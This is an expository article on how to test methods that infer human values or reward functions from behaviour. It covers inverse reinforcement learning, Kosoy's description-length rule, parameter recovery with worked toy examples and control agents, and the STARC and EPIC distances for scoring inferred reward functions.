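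The experiment used four small grid worlds containing lava and a goal square worth 2 points. A simulated person picked the best path on her own list of options, and a simulated robot inferred her reward function while assuming a different list. Regret was the difference between this robot's performance and that of a robot with the right list. The median regret was 0 in every class of error, so assuming the wrong list often made no difference to the robot's performance. The mean regret was highest, at 2.06, when the lists overlapped only in part and the best path was on the robot's list but not on the person's. In one such case, regret reached 24.7. The mean was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's options and a better one that she lacked, and about 0 when the lists overlapped in part but both included the best path.

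The disasters happen because the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person had only two bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of possible paths also included several that were shorter and had less lava. Her path was the worst on that list, so the robot inferred that she was trying to stay out as long and touch as much lava as possible.

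Other errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either list of options, and each list is equally likely to be hers or the one the robot assumes. Whenever assuming the wrong list hurts, swapping the two lists helps by the same amount. A method can therefore score well thanks to a mistaken assumption. Freedman and colleagues could identify these effects because they had written the reward function themselves. A tester in a real supermarket who infers that a shopper loves flashy wrapping can't tell whether the theory has failed, the list of options was wrong, or the shopper really does love flashy wrapping.

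Records that cover only a short time cause similar trouble. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, shows part of a path through a small world and counts six places where the reward could be if the path is optimal. Most real records are also short snapshots, taken of many people. The long ones have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans note that a website may record a student reading course notes most days but is less likely to record her sitting the exam or getting an internship because of it.

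### People change while the tester is watching

IRL normally assumes that the agent's policy stays the same throughout the recording. Giles and Chan dropped this assumption. Their simulated learners began with no information about the value of any action, updated their estimates after each attempt, and made Boltzmann choices based on those estimates. One experiment used a slippery five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, so an observer with no evidence would give the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer who assumed the learner had a fixed policy gave the true reward function barely more than 4%. An observer who treated a practised agent as a learner did about as badly.

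An observer who knows that the person is learning can do much better, and may even learn more from a novice than from an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal chance. An expert has no reason to prefer either button, so her presses don't show which fruit she likes. A novice who presses the left button, gets an apple and presses it again gives some evidence that she likes apples. In the grid, novices were more informative than experts when choices were noisy, but less informative when choices were reliable. The observer also didn't need to know the exact learning rule. For one type of learner, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of slightly wrong rules.

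The inference was worst for the earliest attempts, and Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before recording begins. Practice deals with the lack of skill, but it can also change or reveal tastes. They give the example of a listener who doesn't know how much she likes a kind of music until she has tried it. If her tastes shift during the recording, no single utility function produced all her choices, so the tester has no single answer to compare the result with. Practice also removes the beginner's mistakes that a theory would have to handle outside the laboratory.

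### Much of what people value never shows in their choices

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never found one there, so no record of his behaviour would show this. Behaviour also doesn't show how people value most other possible outcomes, especially new technologies and disasters that have never happened. The *value generalization problem* is his name for the task of inferring these values from the few that behaviour does show.

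Statistics help in some areas. For example, Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy by comparing her with other listeners. But many situations are too personal for such comparisons, and nobody has data on how people would react to an unprecedented catastrophe.

De Font-Reaulx is nevertheless optimistic. He points out that people use what they know of someone's values to guess that person's values about things that have never come up. For example, he is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, since the cousin presumably values his health. An outcome's value to someone is its value to her in itself plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose a woman rates having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about the injection itself,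 being vaccinated is worth 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 to her. An observer who knows how she rates flu and what she thinks the two risks are can work this out before she has ever chosen whether to be vaccinated.

This is a plausible account of how people manage, but de Font-Reaulx supports it with an argument and a proposed formula, not an experiment. It also requires the observer to know the person's beliefs. It doesn't help the tester much, because a test on recorded behaviour covers only the values that people have had a chance to act on. A method could pass that test and still be wrong about how people value a catastrophe, where an error would do the most harm.

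### The theory's own quantities are out of reach

Kosoy's theory is also hard to test because its rule for guessing utilities needs the description length K(U), which no program can calculate for every U. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that specifies U, a tester would have to know what all the shorter programs produce, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. A compression program gives only an upper limit on K(U). Since each bit halves a candidate's weight, an overestimate of 20 bits for one candidate but not for its rival would shift the odds between them by a factor of about a million. If the rule then picked the wrong utility function, the tester wouldn't know whether the rule or the compression program was at fault.

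The competence score g is no easier to estimate, because it depends on how well randomly drawn policies would have done in the agent's place. This is simple to work out for a commuter choosing between two trains. For a real person, it would require knowing how her life would have gone had she followed other policies, which nobody can observe. A simulator could stand in for the world, though inaccurately. Even then, only about one random policy in a billion does as well as a person with a g of 30 bits, so estimating g by plain sampling would require simulating about a billion lives to expect one match.

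In the physicalist version of the theory, the tester must also find the agent in the physical world and decide what counts as its behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smaller version of this problem, using a video of two pilots flying a plane. The frames jump forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, it isn't clear whether the blow is evidence of his values. If software labels it as an action, the inference will treat it as evidence and can't correct the label, because the video doesn't show the mental processes behind the blow.

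### Economists infer preferences from choices all the time

Economists can cope with these problems for many purposes. A railway planning a new direct train needs a good forecast of how many people would use it, whatever its passengers really want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, regard utility functions as useful for this kind of work because such functions organise what economists know about behaviour and help them predict choices that nobody has observed yet. The dispute is about whether the same function also shows what is good for people or what they want.

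That reading rests on assumptions. *Empirical welfare economics* (2025) assumes that consumers prefer more to less, rank bundles of goods consistently, and have concave utility, which means roughly that an even mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. Even with all three assumptions, demand data yield only a partial order, which can leave some pairs of bundles unranked.

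The traditional approach also assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that even this assumption isn't enough to infer well-being from choices, because well-being can depend on the options a person had as well as on what she chose. Someone who always shares her money when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and would be happier if the chance never arose. Letting her choose whether to have the option doesn't show which is true, because turning it down would also be a refusal to share and would bring the same guilt. By the same logic, no choice can rule out that she would be happiest with a painful early death, provided nobody offered her an alternative, so we have to rule it out by common sense instead of choice data.

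Values are even harder to infer from behaviour when people make mistakes. Suppose someone weighs today's pleasures at 1 and those of every later day at 0.7, so she keeps putting off saving. In one account, she values all days equally and gives the later ones too little weight by mistake. In another, she values each day at 0.7 of the day before, which gives weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, and a mistaken anxiety about the future makes her overrate the later days. Both accounts fit the same choices, but she saves too little according to the first and too much according to the second. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, lists these and three more accounts of the same pattern, with different implications for her welfare. Some economists propose accepting a model's conclusions about welfare as long as the choice data don't refute the model. Bernheim replies that this gives no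 reason to prefer one of the five accounts, because all of them would survive the same tests.

Bernheim and Rangel respond by relying on the choices alone, without looking for what lies behind them. They propose that an economist may say x is better for a person than y only if that person never chooses y when x is available. One of their examples is a shopper who picks strawberry jam when only one other flavour is on offer, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Their criterion does not rank strawberry jam against taking nothing. Because it makes no claim about what the shopper really wants, a tester has nothing to compare with a true utility function.

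A more common response is to treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) defend a version of it in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. They begin with choices where the preference is obvious, use these to infer what the person believes, and compare her beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, they look for a general theory of the mistake and use it to interpret her other choices.

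In the example from their earlier paper, a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, although the first pays less on average. After three tails she does the reverse. If she simply likes money, she must think that a run of one side makes the other more likely. Now suppose that after three heads she would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. This would make no sense for someone who understands coins, because 5 of either fruit at even odds beats 4 of either. But she expects tails, so her choice makes sense if she likes oranges enough to prefer 4 of them to 5 apples.

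Kőszegi and Rabin admit that one could still fit every choice she makes by assuming that she understands coins and just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They reject this theory because it is odd and predicts nothing about her behaviour elsewhere, whereas a false belief about coins explains many choices. That is a good reason, but it depends on everyone agreeing that she prefers more money to less, whichever way the coin lands.

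## Building a small test with a known answer

Kőszegi and Rabin could interpret the coin bets only because everyone agrees that the woman likes money. A tester who writes the agent herself doesn't need that agreement, because she chose the agent's values. Cognitive psychologists who fit mathematical models to people's choices routinely test their methods on simulated people, a check called *parameter recovery*.

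### Parameter recovery

A researcher simulates data from a model with known settings, fits the model to the simulated data, and compares the fitted settings with the true ones. As an example, Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, simulate a player who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The player has a learning rate, which sets how far each result shifts her estimate of a machine, and a β that works as in the Boltzmann model. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different settings. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones, but less well when β was below 1 or above 10. Players with a very high β nearly always pick the machine they rate higher, so their choices look much the same whatever its exact value.

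Wilson and Collins attribute a failed recovery either to a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely, or to an experiment too weak for the model. Running the simulation again without noise can help find the cause. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports a preference task in which fitting the model recovered the average of a simulated person's hidden values well, but not the spread of values between items. Without noise, recovery of the average was even better, but recovery of the spread was still only modest. This suggests that the model had more parameters than the choices could determine, which cleaner data would not fix.

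Researchers often report recovery as a correlation between true and fitted values. For instance, *How the self-concept structures social role learning* gives correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 from 200 simulated datasets. Wilson and Collins advise plotting the values as well, which can reveal errors that a correlation misses. Suppose the programmer gives the simulated commuter a β of 0.5 and tries values of 3, 5 and 8 for c, the minutes she would give up to avoid a change. A method that assumes β is 0.1 will return about 7, 17 and 32 from a long enough record. All three estimates are too high, even though they correlate perfectly with the true values.

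Wilson and Collins warn that even a successful recovery shows only the best case, because the mind is probably more complicated than any model a psychologist could write down. Testing value inference is also harder because the tester wants to recover a whole utility function, not one or two numbers, so she has to decide which functions to consider.

### The procedure

1. Write down one claim and the result that would refute it. An example is "if an agent prefers red and errs on no more than one choice in four, the rule gives 'prefers red' more than half of the probability".
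2. List the candidate utility functions and fix the description length of each before running anything. Include one under which the agent doesn't care what happens, and one that merely restates what the agent did, because a faulty rule is likely to pick one of these.
3. Choose a world small enough for a computer to go through every policy, and choose ξ, the baseline distribution from which the random policies come.
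4. Build several agents that share a utility function but make mistakes at different rates, along with some control agents.
5. Run the inference on the record of each agent's behaviour, without giving the method the true answer.
6. Change one thing, such as the error rate, the length of the record or a description length, and run it again.

The SERI MATS team couldn't decide whether to compare an agent with random policies in the situations it is likely to be in now or across a broad range of possible worlds. If the test uses the agent's likely current situations, the comparison might begin just before the agent dies, when its policy hardly matters. If it uses a broad range of worlds, a preference for simple worlds would make the score depend mostly on how the agent does in worlds too simple to be realistic. A toy test avoids the problem by fixing one world, but its result then applies only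 to that world.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes four choices, each among a red, a blue, a green and a yellow option. A policy is a list of four colours, so there are 4⁴ = 256 of them, and the tester draws from them uniformly. She considers three candidates:

- "prefers red", which counts the red choices and takes 3 bits to describe;
- "wants exactly this table of actions", which gives 1 if the four choices are the ones the agent made and 0 otherwise, and takes 8 bits, the number needed to pick one list out of 256;
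- "indifferent", which gives every outcome the same value and takes 1 bit.

The second candidate is the contrived kind that the penalty on long descriptions is meant to rule out. *PreDCA*, a blog post that summarises Kosoy's protocol, gives the example of a table that is really good at being exactly the table it is.

Kosoy's rule gives each candidate a weight of 2^(−K(U) + g). If an agent chooses red all four times, only one policy in 256 does as well by the standard of "prefers red", so that candidate's g is 8 bits and its weight is 2^(−3+8) = 32. The exact table also has a g of 8, because only one policy matches it, but its longer description lowers its weight to 2^(−8+8) = 1. "Indifferent" has a g of 0 and a weight of 2^(−1), or 0.5. "Prefers red" therefore gets 32 of the total weight of 33.5, or 95.5%.

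If the agent makes one mistake, 13 policies choose red at least as often as it does. One always chooses red, and the other twelve have a single wrong colour (four places for the mistake times three possible colours). The competence score falls to log₂(256/13), or 4.30, and the weight of "prefers red" falls to 2.46. The other two weights stay the same, because the exact table now describes the new record and still fits it perfectly. "Prefers red" drops to 62%. With two mistakes, 67 policies do at least as well as the agent, and "prefers red" drops to 24%.

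| What the tester runs | Policies that do as well by "prefers red" | g for "prefers red" | "Prefers red" | Exact table | "Indifferent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 choices, no errors | 1 of 256 | 8.00 | 95.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 choices, 1 error | 13 of 256 | 4.30 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| 4 choices, 2 errors | 67 of 256 | 1.93 | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| 8 choices, 2 errors | 277 of 65,536 | 7.89 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
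| 4 choices, 1 error, 3 extra bits for "prefers red" | 13 of 256 | 4.30 | 17% | 55% | 28% |

The loss of confidence after two errors is mostly reasonable. The agent still chose red twice as often as expected by chance, but about a quarter of random policies choose red at least that often, so four choices are weak evidence of a preference for red. Ranking the exact table first is less reasonable, because that candidate only repeats the recorded choices.

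Doubling the record shows whether the rule can't handle errors or just had too little evidence. With two errors in eight choices, the same rate as one in four, "prefers red" rises from 62% to 95%, because a random policy is much less likely to reach six reds out of eight than three out of four. The exact table gains nothing from the longer record, because it now takes 16 bits to describe, which cancels its extra competence.

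A longer record doesn't always help, though, because with uniform draws the contrived candidate, the exact table, eventually gets more weight than "prefers red". Suppose a 40-bit program reproduces everything the agent does, including its mistakes, so that the exact table never needs more than about 40 bits. After 36 choices with nine errors, "prefers red" has a g of about 31 and a weight of 2²⁸, while the exact table has a g of 72 and a weight of 2³². The exact table is then favoured by about 15 to 1, so a theory can pass the test at eight choices and fail it at 36.

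In the last row of the table, the agent and its record are the same as in the second row, but "prefers red" takes 6 bits to describe instead of 3, and its probability falls from 62% to 17%. Using a different programming language could easily change the length by that much. The effect shrinks as evidence accumulates. With three errors in twelve choices, "prefers red" has a probability of 96% even at 6 bits. A tester should therefore try a range of description lengths and rely only on results that hold across that range.

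The result also depends on which candidates are listed. Of the 256 possible tables, the list includes only the one that matches the record. The other 255 are implausible and get no credit for competence, but if the tester adds them at 8 bits each, their small weights add up to almost 1. In the one-error case, this lowers "prefers red" from 62% to just under 50%, so the example claim in the procedure fails.

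### Controls

A tester who runs only agents that prefer red can't tell whether the rule would infer that preference for any agent. The simplest control is an agent that chooses at random. Of its 256 possible records, 13 (5%) contain at least three red choices, and for each of those the rule assigns "prefers red" a probability above one half. A single run of a random agent would probably not produce one of these false alarms, so the tester should run it many times, or go through all 256 records, to find how often they occur.

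The random agent also exposes a flaw in the set-up. The right answer for it is "indifferent", but that candidate can never come first, because its weight is always 0.5 and the exact table's is always 1. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, proposes a similar Bayesian method and applies it to every structure in a simulated universe, most of which aren't agents in any ordinary sense. He relies on meaningless structures getting a high probability only for constant utility functions, which value every outcome equally. The toy example doesn't give that result when each table is counted as 8 bits. A length of 10 bits is fair for the exact-table candidate, since it must contain the instruction to want the list as well as the list itself, and with that length "indifferent" comes first in 243 of the 256 records.

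Another control is a fixed lookup table. If its list of moves is red, blue, blue, green, the rule sensibly gives the exact table 59% and "prefers red" 11%. But if the list tells the agent to take the third option every time, and the third option is always red, the record is the same as that of an agent that prefers red and never makes a mistake. To tell them apart, the tester has to move the colours around and see whether the agent still picks red. *Discovering Agents* makes the same distinction with a rock that happens to be the best size for blocking a pipe but wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

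The tester should also include an agent whose utility function isn't on the list. One example is an agent that likes red and yellow equally and never makes a mistake. It chooses red at least three times in 5 of the 16 possible records, so nearly a third of the time the rule gives most of the probability to "prefers red", and in one record of the 16 it gives that candidate 95.5%. In the other records the exact table ranks first. The exact table therefore has a second use, because when it ranks first, the tester should suspect that the true utility function is missing from the list.

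Wilson and Collins call this problem the elephant in the room, since a comparison of models only picks the best of those that someone thought to include. They recommend simulating data from every model on the list, fitting all the models to each dataset, and counting how often each one fits best. They also advise calculating the reverse, which is the probability that a model produced the data given that it fits best. The two figures can differ a lot. One of their five models represents inattentive people as pressing buttons at random. In a noisy version of their simulation, this model always fit its own data best, but when it was the best fit to a dataset, the chance that it had produced the data was only 54%. Their most complicated model was the best fit to only 30% of its own datasets, but when it did fit best, the chance that it had produced the data was 97%.

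The tester can run two more controls by adding a reversed utility, "avoids red", to the list at 4 bits. The first checks that the method doesn't assign this goal to the agent that always chooses red. The method passes easily, giving "avoids red" only 0.2%. The second control uses an agent that does avoid red. Even if this agent never slips, "avoids red" gets only 11% after four choices, because 81 of the 256 policies avoid red too. It takes 20 faultless choices to reach 92%. Oesterheld intends his method to give little credit for achieving goals that chance often achieves. His example is entropy, a measure of disorder. It nearly always rises whatever an object does, so its rise is no sign that the object wanted it. A tester who compares two goals should therefore check how often chance achieves each of them, since records of equal length can contain very different amounts of evidence.

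The other reversed control is an agent that wants red but always picks what it wants least, like the commuter who loves changing trains but always chooses badly. The rule will wrongly infer that this agent dislikes red. A tester should run this control anyway and report the error, to show readers where the competence assumption fails.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ran an experiment close to this design in *Agents and Devices*, on the related question of whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal or as merely reacting. In their terms, a device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while the observer describes an agent by the function it optimises. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated how probable its path was under each description. An agent could have any one of the four balloons as its goal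 and would sometimes make a wrong move. A device chose its move based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. These inputs give 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules, before allowing for random slips. Orseau and colleagues gave the two descriptions equal probability at the start.

When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the odds in favour of an agent were almost 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. In the eight coloured choices, a longer record likewise outweighed the errors.

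They also ran into the problem of the missing candidate. On one path the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When an agent could have only a single goal, the device description fitted this path far better. When they then allowed the goal to change, with a probability that falls over time, the agent description fitted better by an enormous margin.

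The test assigned a probability of 92% to the device description for a path of 100 random moves, although neither description fitted the path well. Giving each move a probability of one in four would have made the path about 20 times more probable than the device description did. Including "moves at random" as a third candidate would have made the poor fit obvious.

Orseau and colleagues also noticed that penalties can decide the answer. Finding the best route to a goal takes computation, but the agent description isn't penalised for it. If the tester penalises devices for computing time, almost anything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description. Unless that description is very short, this is a bigger change than the 3 bits that lowered "prefers red" from 62% to 17%.

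They chose the paths by hand and mostly judged the verdicts by whether they seemed right, which is unavoidable with odd cases. They say it would be informative to find out how closely the verdicts match human judgements.

### The 2022 implementation, and the danger of tuning

*Finding Goals in the World Model* describes the SERI MATS team's toy test in one sentence. The team implemented a simple example with a cartesian agent, the simpler kind, and "very small discrete priors" (short lists, with a probability for each item) over utility functions, policies and environments. The post doesn't give the lists, describe the agents or report what the formula returned, so a reader can't tell whether it would have passed any of the controls above.

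Kosoy's rule trades one bit of description length for one bit of competence, and the team doubted that this is the right rate. The post usefully suggests finding a better one by checking which rate best identifies the utility functions of simple test agents. A footnote adds that the credit for competence should perhaps fall again beyond some point, because people are intelligent but not perfect.

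Suppose the tester multiplies g by a number w, so that the rule becomes P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U) + w·g), and tunes w on agents that never make mistakes. Raising w from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "prefers red" for the faultless red-lover from 95.5% to 97%, so she keeps the change. But for the agent with one error, the probability of "prefers red" falls from 62% to 16%, and most of the remaining probability goes to the exact table. If she had tuned on agents with one error in four choices, she would have chosen a w of about 0.9, and with two errors, about 0.65. The best w depends on how often the agents make mistakes, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for people.

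If the tester chose w so that the theory gives the right answers for certain agents, those answers are no longer evidence for the theory. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case, a model with one adjustable number for every choice a person made. It fits perfectly, but it doesn't explain how the person chose and can't predict what she would do in another setting. They recommend measuring the fit on data that wasn't used to fit the model, where possible. Description lengths, the baseline and the list of candidates can be tuned too. For example, a tester is tuning if she raises the exact table's description length from 8 bits to 10 because she disliked the result for the random agent.

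She can still use toy agents for both purposes if she keeps two separate groups. After tuning on one group, she fixes w and everything else, then runs the inference once on the other. The second group has to differ from the first in its utility functions, error rates and record lengths, because a rule tuned on faultless agents with w = 2 could pass on any number of new faultless agents and still fail the first time an agent made a mistake. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the tuning would write the second group.

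## Scoring the inferred utility against the true one

In the tests with coloured options, the tester only had to check whether the rule gave most of the probability to the right candidate. Many methods instead return a numerical utility function, which will rarely match the true one exactly, so the tester has to decide how wrong it is.

The obvious score, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two functions, can mislead badly. If an agent values two options at 1 and 0 and the method returns 10 and 0, the functions are 9 apart even though they express the same preference. If the true values are 0.01 and 0 and the method returns 0 and 0.01, the functions express opposite preferences but are only about 0.014 apart. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that anyone can construct such cases from almost any reward function, by multiplying it by a huge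 positive number or by comparing a tiny version of it with its negative.

### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

A better score would ignore differences that don't affect how the reward functions rank policies. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other.

One of these is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

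Another is *potential shaping*, which pays the agent for entering a state and takes the payment back when it leaves. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The new reward for taking action a in s and arriving in s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9, the station where the commuter changes trains has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. She gets an extra reward of 9 for arriving at the station. One step later she loses 10 for leaving, which discounting reduces to 9, so the visit gains her nothing. On any long path, these rewards and penalties cancel except for a term that depends only on where she started.

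The last is *redistribution over next states*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The commuter's route with a change takes 34 minutes on four mornings in five and 54 on the fifth. A function that always counts this route as 38 minutes gives every policy the same average score as one that counts the actual time. But if the connection starts failing every other morning, the actual time averages 44 minutes and the direct train, at 40, becomes the better choice. The route with a change still scores higher under the function that counts it as 38 minutes. The two functions are equivalent only when the connection fails one morning in five.

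### The STARC distance

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that remove these differences before measuring anything. The version that Skalse and Abate use works as follows:

1. Consider every function that differs from R by shaping and redistribution, and take the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. Divide that function by its size, which removes the scale. If its size is zero, leave it alone.
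3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

For a single choice between two options, shaping adds the same number to both, so the smallest version is the one that averages to zero. The pair (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), and dividing by its size gives (0.71, −0.71). The pair (10, 0) becomes (5, −5) and then also (0.71, −0.71), so the distance between the two is 0. The pair (0.01, 0) also ends at (0.71, −0.71), while (0, 0.01) ends at (−0.71, 0.71). Those results are 2 apart, and the distance is half that, 1, which is the largest possible. An indifferent function such as (3, 3) becomes (0, 0), which is at a distance of 0.5 from any function that has a preference.

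A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues also proved that it bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose someone replaces a policy with another that the inferred function rates at least as highly. The true utility lost, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

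A loss expressed as a fraction can look large even when little time is at stake. For the simulated commuter whose true c is 5, and the method that puts it at 17, the distance between the true and inferred functions is about 0.20 across her three possible outcomes (a direct trip, a successful change and a missed connection). On a morning when she knows that the connection will hold, only the first two outcomes remain. The change is better under the true function, at 39 minutes to 40, but the direct train is better under the inferred one, so the distance rises to 1. She loses only one minute by following the inferred function. Skalse and colleagues would call this a large loss because it is everything she could have lost. That is a reasonable convention, but the tester should report the minutes too.

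### EPIC, and why Skalse and Abate prefer STARC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted functions over a chosen range of transitions. Calculating it doesn't require the transition probabilities of a particular world. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policies even in unseen worlds, provided the chosen range includes the transitions those policies make.

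Skalse and Abate use STARC instead, mainly for reasons given by Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave. EPIC can give a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically in every world. Its guarantee also measures regret against the size of the numbers in the reward function, rather than against the gap between the best and worst policies, which is what matters. The numbers can be very large while that gap is tiny, in which case the guarantee allows even the worst policy. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, EPIC correlated with regret at 0.778 and a comparable STARC distance at 0.856.

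EPIC's independence from any particular world is still useful. The commuter's flat charge and her actual travel time have a STARC distance of 0 when the connection fails one morning in five, even though they lead to opposite choices when it fails every other morning. Their EPIC distance is above 0. Skalse and colleagues propose calculating STARC with the probabilities of the world where someone will use the function, which works if the tester knows that world. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's independence means it evaluates a learned reward function on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate.

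Both distances are easiest to trust in a small world, where a computer can calculate STARC exactly. When Skalse and colleagues estimated it by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task, on a scale that runs to 2, they got about 0.9 for two equivalent functions, which should be 0 apart, and 1.7 for a function and its negative. The estimates were in the right order, but their sizes meant little.

### Regret, and why the world has to change

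A tester can also use regret directly as the score, by finding the best policy for the inferred utility function and measuring that policy's regret under the true one.

Suppose an agent wants red, and the red option is always the leftmost of four. "Prefers red" and "prefers left" lead to the same choice every time, so both have zero regret. The STARC distance between them in this world is also 0, because the two functions agree on every outcome possible there. In a second world, red is never leftmost. "Prefers red" still has zero regret, but "prefers left" gives the wrong choice every time, and the distance between them is 0.82. If the tester instead shuffles the positions at random, "prefers left" gives the wrong choice three times in four.

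The same thing can happen when only the chance of an accident changes. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff. If every move goes as intended, both have the same best policy. If the agent may slip sideways, the best policy for Cliff is to take the top row, which carries a penalty of 1, to avoid falling into a square with a penalty of 4. A test without slipping would therefore wrongly accept one function as a substitute for the other. In Skalse and Abate's terms, two reward functions can share their best policies but rank other policies differently, and a change in the environment can expose those differences. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, a method that ranks C above B causes no harm until A becomes unavailable.

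Regret and distance can rank the same candidates differently. In the earlier worked example, the agent chose red three times out of four. Someone who acts on the exact-table candidate repeats those choices and misses one red option, while someone who acts on "indifferent" chooses at random and misses three on average, so the table has the lower regret. But if we treat the 256 lists of colours as options in one large choice, the STARC distance from "prefers red" is 0.65 for the table and 0.5 for "indifferent". The table is farther away because the distance takes in every comparison between policies, and the table rates 255 of the 256 lists as equally bad. When a rule returns probabilities, the tester can average either score over the candidates. Here the average regret is about 0.63 red options out of four, and the average distance is 0.23.

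### The case against scoring performance

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) decided against scoring performance in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They argue that people infer a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, because they don't know which environment they will need it in. Some environment will always magnify a small disagreement. For example, suppose the inferred function wrongly gives a reward of 0.01 for each step spent in a corner, and the agent must choose at the start between that corner and a goal worth 10. If the world lasts 100 steps, the corner seems worth 1 and the agent goes to the goal. If it lasts 10,000 steps, the corner seems worth 100, so the agent goes there and misses the goal's reward of 10.

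Hong and colleagues therefore measured the squared distance between the two reward functions' parameters, the numbers that define them. They admit that a small change in the parameters might change the rewards abruptly, and suggest a measure like EPIC as a future improvement. Skalse and Abate object more strongly, because a distance of this kind put opposite preferences 0.014 apart.

On the other hand, people want the inferred function for the performance it produces. The theorems about STARC and EPIC matter because they connect these distances to regret. A distance can also overstate how much an error matters. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a world that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies do equally well there, so errors in the reward function don't affect performance.

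Gleave and colleagues also object to performance scores because training a policy for each inferred function takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may only mean that the training failed. Neither objection applies to a toy world small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. Hong and colleagues' objection still applies, because the tester has to choose the worlds. A sensible tester fixes a set of changed worlds before running the inference, reports the regret in each, and also reports a distance to give some idea of the worlds left out.

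### Low error and a bad policy

An inferred reward function can also have a low error score but be badly wrong in states that the test rarely covered. Gleave and colleagues constructed an example in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Their reward function, Mirage, is identical to the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Over random movements, which rarely reach that spot, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, about half that of a learned function that trained a nearly expert policy. Along an expert's route, Mirage's distance was 0.00005. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only when Gleave and colleagues mixed random and expert movements.

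Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward function to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. This happens because optimising the function leads the agent into situations the data rarely covered.

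A learned reward function can also fail when researchers reuse it. In the same maze, two policies trained together with their reward functions scored −5.4 and −5.1. When Gleave and colleagues used the finished reward functions to train new policies from scratch, those scored −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call these relearning failures and complain that many studies evaluate only the policy trained alongside the reward. A tester should therefore give the inferred function to a new planner.

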